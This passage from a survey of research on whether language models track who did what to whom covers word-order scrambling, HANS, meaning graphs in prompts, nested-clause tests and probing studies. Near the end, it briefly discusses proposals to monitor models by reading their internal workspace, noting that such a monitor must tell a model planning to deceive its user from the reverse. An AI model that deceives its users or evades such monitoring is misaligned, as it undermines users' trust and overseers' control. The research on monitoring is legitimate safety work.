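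These models were less sensitive to the grammatical edit than to the scrambling, even though only the grammatical edit produces a new sentence with its own correct label. Shuffling moves more words, which may explain part of the gap. Many of the exchanges were also not role swaps, because the nouns were chosen at random. For example, one exchange produced a question about how smoking cancer can give you "lung marijuana".

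Pham and colleagues found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads link similar words in the question and the passage, wherever those words occur. Switching these heads off cut accuracy on the selected QNLI examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. A model that relies on such links can get a scrambled pair right and a role swap wrong, because the links don't depend on word order.

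### When the words already give the order

A more charitable explanation for the tolerance of scrambling is that word order is usually redundant. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this with a program that searches for the most probable order for a set of words. The program cuts a sentence into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the result if the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. They found that the words of an English sentence can rarely form another sentence with a substantially different message. Shuffling lowered accuracy on most GLUE tasks, but putting the words in their most probable order removed most or all of the loss. Their example of an exception is a role swap, where the same words can describe a hungry cat chasing a scared mouse or the mouse chasing the cat.

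Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained T5, a Google language model, to put scrambled Wikipedia sentences back in order, then tested it on two kinds of short sentence. The model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one of the two participants could do the throwing. It restored 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either person could beat the other, which is about what it would get by choosing at random between the two possible orders. Role-swap tests use sentences of the second kind, so tolerance of scrambling cannot help with them.

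Chen and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, pmi(s;t) = log₂(q(s|t)/p(s)), to measure how much a scrambled sentence t reveals about the original s. A language model gives p(s), the probability of the original sentence, and q(s|t) is its probability given the scrambled words. Across seven tasks, they tested whether RoBERTa kept its label more often when pmi was high. The estimated effect was 1.87, but its interval, −0.09 to 3.67, just included zero. Sentiment and MRPC labels hardly depended on pmi, while answers to yes-or-no questions and judgements about causes did.

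This measure reveals little about roles, however. If the two orders of "Sam beats John" are equally likely, q is 1/2 instead of 1, and the pmi falls by only one bit, for example from 20 to 19 for a sentence with a probability of 2⁻²⁰. That bit is the whole difference between a sentence and its role swap, and differences in length and vocabulary can easily hide it.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, studied sentences in which the nouns' usual roles suggest the wrong reading, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the early layers of BERT and GPT-2, a noun's vector mostly reflected the role that noun usually plays. In later layers, word order was crucial to the vectors of nouns in unexpected roles. Tests on ordinary sentences can miss this effect because a noun's usual role and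 the word order agree there.

### What survives training on shuffled text

In another project, Sinha and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa on sentences with their words shuffled. After fine-tuning on ordinary text, these models did almost as well on GLUE as a model pretrained normally. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the same models had still learned something about word order.

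A simple classifier was trained to predict from the vectors of two words which came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80.4% of the time with the normal model, 71.8% with the model trained on shuffled words, and 50.2% with a model that received no position information. The shuffled text still held some information about order, partly because whole words were shuffled before RoBERTa split rare ones into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. Some words in short sentences also kept their original neighbours by chance.

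Shuffling also lowered scores less on GLUE than on a group of tasks that depend more on context. The gap between the normal and shuffled models averaged 3.3 points on GLUE, leaving out CoLA, and 8.1 points on the other group. One task in that group consists of Winograd schemas, in which a model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Solving this example requires knowing who explained and who listened. The normal model scored 73.5% on the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model 62.9%, and the model without positions 63.1%. On WinoGrande, a larger set of such problems with two choices each, the scores were 62.9%, 55.7% and 52.7%.

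When the answer depended on roles, the model pretrained on shuffled words did little or no better than one with no access to word order, even after fine-tuning. This fits the HANS results for ordinary BERT, which had already learned from ordinary sentences and improved a great deal after training on a few hundred swapped examples.

### Training classifiers to reject scrambled text

Sinha and colleagues' remedy makes the classifier unsure about scrambled text. For each training pair, they add one shuffled copy and train RoBERTa to minimise

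−log p(y | premise, hypothesis) − H(shuffled copy)

where H is the entropy of its three label probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. Accuracy on MNLI stayed the same (90.5% before and 90.8% after), and Ω_max fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. They saw room for improvement because the figure did not approach zero, but about a third is the natural floor. A classifier with three labels has to choose one, and if it gives every scrambled pair the same label, it will be right for about a third of them.

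Pham and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa first to tell real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, and then on the target task. Its sensitivity to shuffling rose to between 1.5 and almost 2 times its earlier level, for example from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE. Accuracy rose by one point on ordinary RTE pairs and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other GLUE tasks.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, gave the classifier a fourth label, "invalid", for scrambled pairs. They trained it on equal numbers of ordinary and scrambled pairs, and made the scrambled ones by shuffling single words, two-word runs or three-word runs. BERT trained this way on MNLI flagged more than 99% of pairs with a word-shuffled premise or hypothesis, but only 1.4% of ordinary pairs. It was as good at spotting scrambled pairs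 from ANLI, which it had not trained on.

They also tested the classifier on HANS, whose sentences are all grammatical. Accuracy on false subsequence hypotheses rose from 0.6% to 38.1%, and on false constituent hypotheses from 2.7% to 11.5%, with almost no loss on the true ones. Accuracy also rose on false overlap hypotheses but fell on true ones, which suggests that part of the gain came from the classifier predicting entailment less often.

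BERT can become almost perfect at spotting scrambled text and still accept most of HANS's false subsequence and constituent hypotheses. The training does transfer, though, whereas the shuffled pairs in the 2020 augmentation experiments produced no transfer, perhaps because they were far fewer and had random labels. Adding swapped sentences to the training data is still the more direct fix for role swaps.

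### Scrambled text and newer models

Large language models can still use heavily scrambled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), reasoning models read worked solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and had to give the final answer. They kept between 62% and 90% of their performance when the words of each solution were shuffled. When random words replaced the solution, they scored at most 2.7%, no better than with no solution. But finding the answer in a solution may take little more than spotting the right numbers, so the result is weak evidence about whether models track relations between participants.

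Language models' internal states depend on word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models by checking whether they treat the same sentences as similar. Agreement was 0.47 when both models read the intact sentences, 0.44 when one read a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one read scrambled words. In the first layer, scrambled text matched almost as well as intact text, and the difference grew with depth. If the models represented only which words were present, scrambling would not have lowered agreement.

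Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested whether models can put scrambled text back in order. Their test, OrderProbe, uses 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, because each has only one correct order, while a scrambled sentence may have several. Twelve models released between 2023 and 2025 had to restore each expression from all 23 wrong orders. Without further prompting, they succeeded 12% to 31% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the best score to 62%, from DeepSeek-V3.2. People restored between 47% and 89%, depending on the script.

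The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly but failed to restore its order. Verb-object expressions were among the harder ones, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the one-way dependency between verb and object. This resembles the problem of roles, but OrderProbe tests whether models can restore a conventional sequence, which is partly a matter of memory. It does not test whether they can judge what follows from what, so a model could fail it and still reject every role swap.

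Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to the question of roles. They used triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the sentence's words but means something else. At each layer of a model, they represented all three as vectors and counted a success if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. In one triplet, the sentence is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The distractor exchanges the objects of the two verbs, which is similar to a role swap.

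Sentences that shared words had closer vectors at every layer, though the effect was weaker in later layers. Models trained to produce sentence vectors were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, including who was the subject and who the object. Entity replacement had also been easy for the 2020 classifiers. These results are distances between whole-sentence vectors, which can be small even if the model keeps information about roles elsewhere, so they apply most directly to search and similarity tools that compare texts this way.

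## Large language models as judges of entailment

A large language model can judge entailment without fine-tuning on MNLI. The user prompts it with an instruction, the premise and the hypothesis, then reads its answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the pair, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. Such a model has not learned the overlap rule from MNLI's labels, so one might expect it to handle role swaps better than BERT did.

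### Prompted models on HANS

Early prompted models did no better than BERT. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) introduced a model with 530 billion parameters. The models in its comparison scored at chance on HANS with zero-shot prompts. The new model improved sharply with more solved examples in the prompt, but OpenAI's much smaller GPT-2 never did substantially better than chance. An overall score at chance could come from guessing or from the overlap rule, which also scores 50% on HANS.

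Two years later, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on examples in six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Their zero-shot scores on HANS and MNLI were poor. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. A plausible reason is that the examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, which it can't easily work out from the instruction alone.

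Size and training time mattered too. When Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models from scratch on two trillion tokens, the one with 8 billion parameters was still no better than chance on HANS at the end of training. They also searched the training text for eight-token matches with HANS sentences and found almost none. Memorised test items are therefore unlikely to explain good HANS scores, at least in models trained on similar text.

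Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and accepted only yes or no. It scored 82% on HANS, both zero-shot and with five solved examples. That is well above chance and higher than the 75% that earlier work reported for GPT-3.5 and the 76% that crowdworkers averaged in 2019, but below the linguists' 97%. The paper reports only an overall HANS score, so it doesn't give GPT-4o's accuracy on role swaps.

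### Writing the roles into the prompt

If a model gets roles wrong because English marks them only through word order, it might help to mark them explicitly. Min and colleagues tried this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. Here are the graphs for a sentence and its role swap:

```
The lawyer pushed the doctor.

(p / push-01
    :ARG0 (l / lawyer)
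    :ARG1 (d / doctor))

The doctor pushed the lawyer.

(p / push-01
    :ARG0 (d / doctor)
    :ARG1 (l / lawyer))
```

Each pair of brackets is a node of the graph. The letter before the slash labels the node, and the word after it is the concept. The number in "push-01" identifies one sense of the verb. The links :ARG0 and :ARG1 connect the verb to its participants, which for "push" are the one who pushes and the one who gets pushed.

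The graph ignores word order. "The doctor was pushed by the lawyer" has the same graph as "The lawyer pushed the doctor", so a reader who compares the :ARG0 links can accept the passive and reject the swap, "The doctor pushed the lawyer". Classifiers from 2019 confused these two constructions most.

Min and colleagues used an existing program to convert every sentence in HANS and in MNLI's development set into a graph. They then gave GPT-4o the sentences, the graphs, or both.

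| Zero-shot prompt contains | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 82% | 91% |
| Sentences and graphs | 87% | 75% |
| Graphs only | 70% | 68% |

The graphs raised the HANS score by five points and lowered the MNLI score by sixteen. The same pattern held with five solved examples in the prompt, where sentences and graphs together scored 88% on HANS and 75% on MNLI.

### Why the graphs helped on HANS and hurt on MNLI

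Min and colleagues concluded that the graphs made small differences between two sentences more noticeable, which led GPT-4o to answer "no" more often, but did not help it reason about meaning. With the graphs added, GPT-4o gave 1,759 more "no" answers on HANS and 2,274 more on MNLI.

These counts also allow a rough estimate of how many of the extra "no" answers were correct. HANS has 30,000 pairs, so a five-point rise in accuracy is about 1,500 more correct answers. If x is the net number of extra rejections among false hypotheses, which are correct, and y is the net number among true hypotheses, which are mistakes, then x + y = 1,759 and x − y ≈ 1,500, so x ≈ 1,630 and y ≈ 130. Even allowing for rounding in the published scores, more than four fifths of the extra rejections on HANS must have been correct.

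On MNLI, the same calculation gives about 350 extra correct rejections and 1,920 extra wrong ones. Only about a third of MNLI's 9,815 pairs are entailments, so the graphs led GPT-4o to reject more than half of the true hypotheses. This assumes that Min and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction when scoring MNLI, since a yes-or-no answer cannot separate them. On that scoring, the 68% for graphs alone is barely above the roughly two thirds that a model would get by always answering "no".

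The difference between the datasets probably comes from how their true hypotheses are worded. In HANS, a true hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and its graph is often identical to the premise's graph or a part of it. In MNLI, a true hypothesis usually paraphrases the premise. Min and colleagues give the example of a premise about shopping malls where "everything you're looking for is available" and the hypothesis "Everything can be found inside a shopping mall". The two graphs score only 27.7 out of 100 on Min and colleagues' measure of overlap.

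The graphs for the lawyer and the doctor overlap much more, even though neither sentence implies the other. They share all three concepts but neither role link, so three of their five parts (60%) match. A model that treated low overlap as a sign of non-entailment would therefore do worse on ordinary paraphrases than on role swaps. Min and colleagues found statistical evidence of this tendency, since GPT-4o's answers depended more on graph overlap than the correct labels did.

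GPT-4o's extra "no" answers on HANS were mostly right, so a general shift toward non-entailment describes its MNLI results better than its HANS results. But the HANS gain is weak evidence that GPT-4o read the role links. If it had, the graphs alone should have been enough for it to judge swaps and passives. With graphs alone, it accepted about 1,100 more false hypotheses than with sentences alone and rejected about 2,500 more true ones.

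### Graphs in fine-tuned classifiers, and wrong graphs

BERT did not learn to use the role links either. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI with graphs in place of the sentences, it answered "entailment" for 98.3% of HANS pairs, compared with 94.7% for ordinary text. They suggest that it had learned to count shared nodes, which is the lexical overlap heuristic applied to graphs. Counting shared nodes would not detect a role swap, because a sentence and its role swap have exactly the same nodes.

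When BERT received both the sentences and the graphs, it made the opposite mistake, labeling about 87% of HANS pairs "non-entailment". It even gave that label to the pair "Clearly the bankers waited" and "The bankers waited". Its accuracy was 47%, which implies that it accepted only about 10% of the entailed hypotheses and 16% of the non-entailed ones. Its MNLI accuracy was almost unchanged at 83%, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

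The graphs can also be wrong. Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026), in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, studied AMR parsers, which turn sentences into graphs. The best parsers now agree with expert annotators about as well as the experts agree with each other, but they still misidentify who did what to whom in some sentences. In one case, the parser marked the teacher as the one who leaves, when it was the student.

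Such errors barely lower the standard score, which counts matching pieces, because one wrong link leaves most of the graph intact. Yuen and colleagues built a repair program around GPT-4o, which found something to correct in about 31% of a set of deliberately difficult sentences and 6% of a more ordinary set. Min and colleagues chose their parser for convenience and note that others score higher, so some of their graphs may have reversed the roles they were meant to clarify, although HANS's short sentences should be easier to parse than most.

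### Who did what in nested clauses

HANS sentences have few participants, so a model that tracks roles in them might lose track in longer ones. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, October 2025) tests this with centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. To understand the longer sentence, a reader matches the nouns and verbs from the inside out. The boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed.

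The CenterBench dataset has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half are plausible. In the other half, a program gave each noun the actions of the next noun, and the last noun those of the first. In a sentence about a doctor, a police officer and a lawyer, for example, the doctor patrols, the police officer cross-examines and the lawyer diagnoses. A model that relies on what doctors usually do will answer wrongly, but one that follows the grammar can still answer correctly.

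The dataset has six questions for each participant, 9,720 in all. The two easy questions, which ask what the participant did and who acted on whom, are the closest to a role-swap test. The others ask how many participants there are, what a participant did when the question identifies it only by what happened to it, and which events led to or followed from an action.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. For DeepSeek, the reasoning version was a separate model, R1. Without reasoning, accuracy over all questions fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Implausible sentences were about as hard as plausible ones up to two nested clauses, and harder beyond that.

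The next table gives Claude's accuracy on the easy questions.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
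| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

With one nested clause, Claude rarely mixed up the participants, even when the sentence was implausible. With six nested clauses and no reasoning, it answered 81% of the easy questions about plausible sentences correctly, but 43% of those about implausible ones. Much of its apparent skill on the long plausible sentences therefore came from knowing what usually happens.

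The two halves differ in more than plausibility, though. Many of the implausible verbs end in a preposition, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", which makes it harder to see where one verb stops and the next starts. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both the plausibility of the events and how often the words occur together, and argue that the two cannot be separated. The gap is good evidence that familiar wording helps, but it probably overstates how much the models rely on knowledge of the world.

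The paper's headline figure, a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, also looks too high as a summary. When results are grouped by depth and difficulty, only three of Claude's eighteen gaps are that large, all on easy questions with four or more nested clauses. On medium and hard questions, the gap never exceeded nine points in either direction.

The hard questions are a poorer test of roles. One type asks for the consequence of a participant's "involvement", and for the dog in "The dog that the mailman startled barked" the expected answer is "none". The models averaged 14.8% on this type for plausible sentences and 20.4% for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues infer that familiar associations mislead the models, but such low scores may also mean that the models misunderstood the question.

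### What reasoning changed

Reasoning removed most of the errors in the table. When sentences had six nested clauses, it raised Claude's accuracy on the implausible ones from 43.0% to 91.9% and shrank the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to under three. For Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more on the plausible sentences, so its effect on the gap depends on the model.

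The models' written reasoning also shows some of the ways they went wrong. In one implausible sentence, the teacher reads the mailman his rights. Gemini answered that nobody read the mailman his rights, although the grammar was clear. DeepSeek reached the right answer to the same question after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, while Claude needed 601. In another case, Gemini attached the wrong verb to a bicycle because "cycled around" suited it better than "orbited".

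Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on simple questions. On the medium questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with reasoning. Claude and DeepSeek both sometimes counted the participants correctly, then changed to a wrong answer as they continued reasoning.

The study also included 24 human volunteers, who each saw one sentence. On plausible sentences, they scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as the number of nested clauses rose from one to four. The study used only one sentence at each depth, so this pattern could easily be due to the choice of sentences, and the comparison with the models is not informative.

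People scored much lower than the best models in a larger comparison, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025). Both were given sentences with two nested clauses, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and had to say whom the student liked. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 90%, against 32% for people. People scored low partly because they saw each word for only 400 milliseconds and could not go back.

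Those questions were always about the innermost clause, so a model can answer them from the fragment "the teacher that the student liked" alone, whereas CenterBench asks about every participant. Even so, GPT-4.1's 90% is close to Claude's 88% on plausible sentences of the same depth, so the two studies seem to agree more than their titles suggest.

Role errors also have sources other than depth. Amouyal and colleagues also tested "The chef hired last month worked overtime" and asked whether the chef hired someone. The chef was hired, but a reader may at first take "hired" as the main verb and make the chef the agent. On such sentences, o3 scored 95%, GPT-4.1 76%, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting 65%, and people 42%. The high reasoning setting raised GPT-5's score by 29 points.

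### Reversed roles under distraction

A yes-or-no question about a single sentence is close to an entailment judgement. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked such questions about sentences with sensible and reversed roles. For example, a model was given "The cocktail blended the bartender" and had to say whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The right answer is no, but a model that corrects the sentence to what the writer probably meant will say yes.

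They tested seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, to see whether a second task pushes models towards the plausible reading, as it does with people. The models read the sentence alone, read it with arithmetic problems scattered among its words, or read it that way and also had to solve the problems.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before answering, stayed close to 100% throughout. GPT-4o's accuracy on the reversed sentences dropped in four of six constructions when it also had to do the arithmetic. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did worse whenever the text contained arithmetic, even when they didn't need to do it. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models made the most errors on passives and on sentences about giving something to someone or buying something for them, where small words like "by", "to" and "for" mark the roles. BERT had similar trouble with the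 passives in HANS.

The high scores without the arithmetic distraction are partly a result of selection. Emura and Sugawara kept only models that got at least 70% of the reversed sentences right without distraction, and then dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80%. For every model, this removed two constructions that mark the recipient by word order alone. The study therefore shows that distraction can bring back errors about roles, but not how common those errors are in ordinary use.

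### Models released in 2026

No HANS, PAWS or role-swap score appears to have been published for a model released in 2026. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and the CenterBench models by mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Some papers from 2026 still test older or very small models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, includes a few-shot HANS score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, which has about one billion parameters.

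*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) compared two recent small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, with two human annotators on ordinary entailment, using 315 Hebrew sentence pairs. Gemini agreed with the dataset's labels on 79.9% of the pairs and GPT-5.4 mini on 73.7%, while the annotators agreed on 82.9% and 89.1%. Both models were weakest on contradictions, where GPT-5.4 mini matched only 45.7% of the labels. One annotator matched only 63.2% of them, so some of the labels may be debatable. The results do not separate role swaps from other contradictions.

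The closest published test of roles on a newer model uses a different construction. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked who leaves in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary leaves in the first and John in the second, so a model that picks the noun nearest "to leave" gets only the first right.

Google's Gemma-4 E4B, a small open model, scored 52.1% when answering questions and 60.4% when choosing paraphrases, where guessing gives 50%. The version trained to follow instructions scored 43.8% and 50.0%. The test had only 48 items across English, Chinese and German, so a difference of a few points is one or two items.

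Larger models did better, but not on every verb. Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, chose the right paraphrase for 95.8% of the sentences with verbs like "told" and 58.3% of those with verbs like "promised". One would expect this pattern from a model that still relies on the nearest noun to identify who acts. Lu and colleagues did not test the largest models, so their results don't show whether those models make the same mistake.

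## Role information inside language models

When a model gets a role swap wrong, test scores alone cannot show whether it lacks the information about who did what or has the information but does not use it (the Missed Connection Hypothesis, proposed for BERT). Researchers have therefore measured how strongly a model expects a particular verb after two participants, and searched its internal vectors for signs of the participants' roles.

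### Predicting the verb

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT 44 pairs of unfinished sentences. In one pair, a restaurant owner forgot "which customer the waitress had …" in the first sentence and "which waitress the customer had …" in the second.

"Served" suits the first sentence but not the second. Both contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give "served" the same probability in each.

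The sentences come from a 2016 experiment by Chow and colleagues, who measured readers' N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It tends to be stronger when the word is less expected. The N400 to "served" was about the same in both orders, so readers' first expectations seem to depend on who is in the sentence and not yet on who does what. When people had time to fill in the blank, they did use the roles. The share who chose a given verb was on average 23 percentage points higher in the order that suited it.

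BERT was also sensitive to the order of the nouns, but only weakly. The larger version gave the verb a higher probability in the right order 86.4% of the time, and the smaller version 75.0%, where chance is 50%. When Ettinger counted only differences of more than one percentage point, these figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. The larger BERT's probability for "served" was 60 percentage points higher in the right order, but "served" was still its top guess when the customer was acting on the waitress.

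Ettinger concluded that BERT can tell a sentence from its role-reversed version but knows too little about typical events, or about how the roles affect which events are typical.

### From 44 pairs to 750

With so few sentences, chance can easily decide which of two models looks better. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a larger set of 1,500 sentences, and discarded about two thirds of its output by hand. One pair is "The librarian documented which journalist the celebrities had avoided" and "The librarian documented which celebrities the journalist had interviewed". With the larger set, the chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models rose from 26% to 72%.

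The researchers tested 22 models, counting an answer as correct if the expected verb was among the model's five most probable words. RoBERTa-large scored 55.7% on the original sentences and 26.1% on the new sentences. The best score on the new sentences was 29.0%, and GPT-3 scored 24.6% on sentences it had written.

These low scores are poor evidence that the models confuse roles, because many verbs fit each blank. Celebrities might have avoided, sued, invited or thanked a journalist, for example. Human annotators given one guess produced the expected verb only 10% of the time, and their agreement with each other was barely above chance. Some pairs also have the same expected verb in both orders, so Shivagunde and colleagues could not repeat Ettinger's comparison between orders, the part of the test that isolated roles. The larger set is therefore less suitable for studying role swaps, although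 it is better for ranking models.

### Swapping a participant versus replacing one

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, again compared the orders and added two other edits.

| Edit | Verb fits | Verb does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | … which customer the waitress served … | … which waitress the customer served … |
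| Replace one participant | … which illustrator the author had hired … | … which readers the author had hired … |
| Change the verb's form | The hearty meal was devoured … | The hearty meal was devouring … |

They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. Suppose a model gives "served" a probability of 1/4 in the first context and 1/16 after the swap. The surprisals are 2 and 4 bits, so the swap has an effect of 2 bits. An effect near zero means that the model gives the verb about the same probability in both contexts.

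The researchers tested seven models from 2018 and 2019: three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa. Swapping the participants had a smaller effect than replacing one of them, and the smallest GPT-2 showed no effect of swapping. Similarly, in the experiment by Chow and colleagues, people's first response, the N400, changed when one participant was replaced but not when the two traded places.

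The models differ from people on the third edit, which replaces "devoured" with "devouring". People's N400 does not respond to this edit either, but all seven models responded to it more strongly than to any other. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models do not process roles as people do. The change from "-ed" to "-ing" is visible in the verb itself, so a model may detect an unusual word sequence without tracking who devoured what.

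Lee and colleagues then trained a probe, here a linear classifier, at each layer of four of the models to predict from the verb's vector whether the verb fitted its sentence. For swapped participants, the probe stayed near chance on the smallest GPT-2, reached about 70% on the medium GPT-2 and the larger BERT, and reached about 90% on the large RoBERTa. In RoBERTa's final layer, accuracy fell to about 70%, so some of the information in the middle of the network had apparently become harder to recover just before the model made its prediction.

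Lee and colleagues also looked for an attention head that links the verb to its subject. In the smallest GPT-2, the best head gave 53% of the verb's attention to the subject and about 18% to the object, and swapping the two nouns barely changed these figures. They inferred that the model identifies the right subject but fails to work out which verbs suit it. This inference is shaky because in "which customer the waitress served" the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a head that simply attended to the nearest noun would produce the same figures.

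### Which sentences are most alike?

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the vectors of whole sentences with people's judgements of similarity. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the open model Persimmon (8 billion). They chose models trained only to predict words, without further training on human feedback, to test whether word prediction is enough to teach roles.

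The first experiment started from 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and made four versions of each.

| Version | Same roles? | Same construction? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No |
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No |

If a model's sentence vectors mostly reflect meaning, the original should be closer to the passive than to the role swap. Denning and colleagues measured closeness with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. They first rescaled each unit by its usual activity so a few very active units would not dominate the result.

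All four models placed the original sentence closer to the role swap than to the passive, whereas 117 students rated the passive as much more similar to the original than the swap was. The students rated the swap as no more similar to the original than the fourth version, which also changed the construction and the words.

This shows that construction and shared words influence the vectors more than roles do, but the vectors may still contain information about roles. A sentence vector also has to help predict the next word, which depends partly on the construction, whereas the participants were probably judging what the sentences meant. Rizwan and colleagues' comparisons of sentence vectors have the same limitation.

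### Searching units and attention heads

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for role information in any part of the network. To keep the classifier from relying on cues such as the word "by" and the order of the names, they wrote each event in twelve constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Each construction also had a version in which the woman was the giver. Fifty such events gave 1,200 sentences.

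The test worked in four steps:

1. Take two sentences about the same event in different constructions, and subtract one sentence's vector from the other's.
2. Train a linear classifier to judge from the result whether the two sentences have the same giver.
3. Train it on ten of the constructions and test it on the other two.
4. Repeat this for all 66 ways of choosing the two test constructions.

Accuracy was mostly below 60% (chance is 50%). At the best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions in the test. One would expect such variation from a classifier that had learned features of particular constructions.

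The classifier's design may explain part of this weakness. If one direction in the vector is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives, subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's gives 0 when the givers match, and +2 or −2 when they differ, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it cannot put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. Even with perfect role information, it would get at most 75% of the pairs right if the sentences came in arbitrary order. Some scores were higher, so the order may not have been arbitrary, but low scores on this test are still weak evidence that the information is missing.

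The results were clearer for attention heads. The researchers could test these only in BERT, because the other models' heads attend only to earlier words. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they collected ten attention weights per sentence, measuring how strongly the giver, the recipient, the verb and the object attended to one another. They then trained the same kind of classifier on those weights.

Several attention heads scored well, and the best, in the eleventh of twelve layers, reached 79%. As a rough comparison, 70% of people rated the pair with matching roles as more similar. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most constructions, wherever they appeared in the sentence. This is better evidence of role information than Lee and colleagues' subject head, because the giver was often not the noun nearest the verb.

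### A doctor, a lawyer and four sentences

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied whether the workspace of larger and newer models holds roles. The workspace is the part of a model's internal state made up of directions that correspond to words, and other researchers had proposed monitoring models by reading it. Such a monitor would need roles to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, because both involve the same concepts.

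The researchers vary a participant's role and position separately in their test sentences. They follow each sentence with the question "Who treated someone?" and record the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer" as the next word. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P(doctor)/P(lawyer), so they are positive when the model gives "doctor" the higher probability.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
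|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 0.994 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 0.995 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

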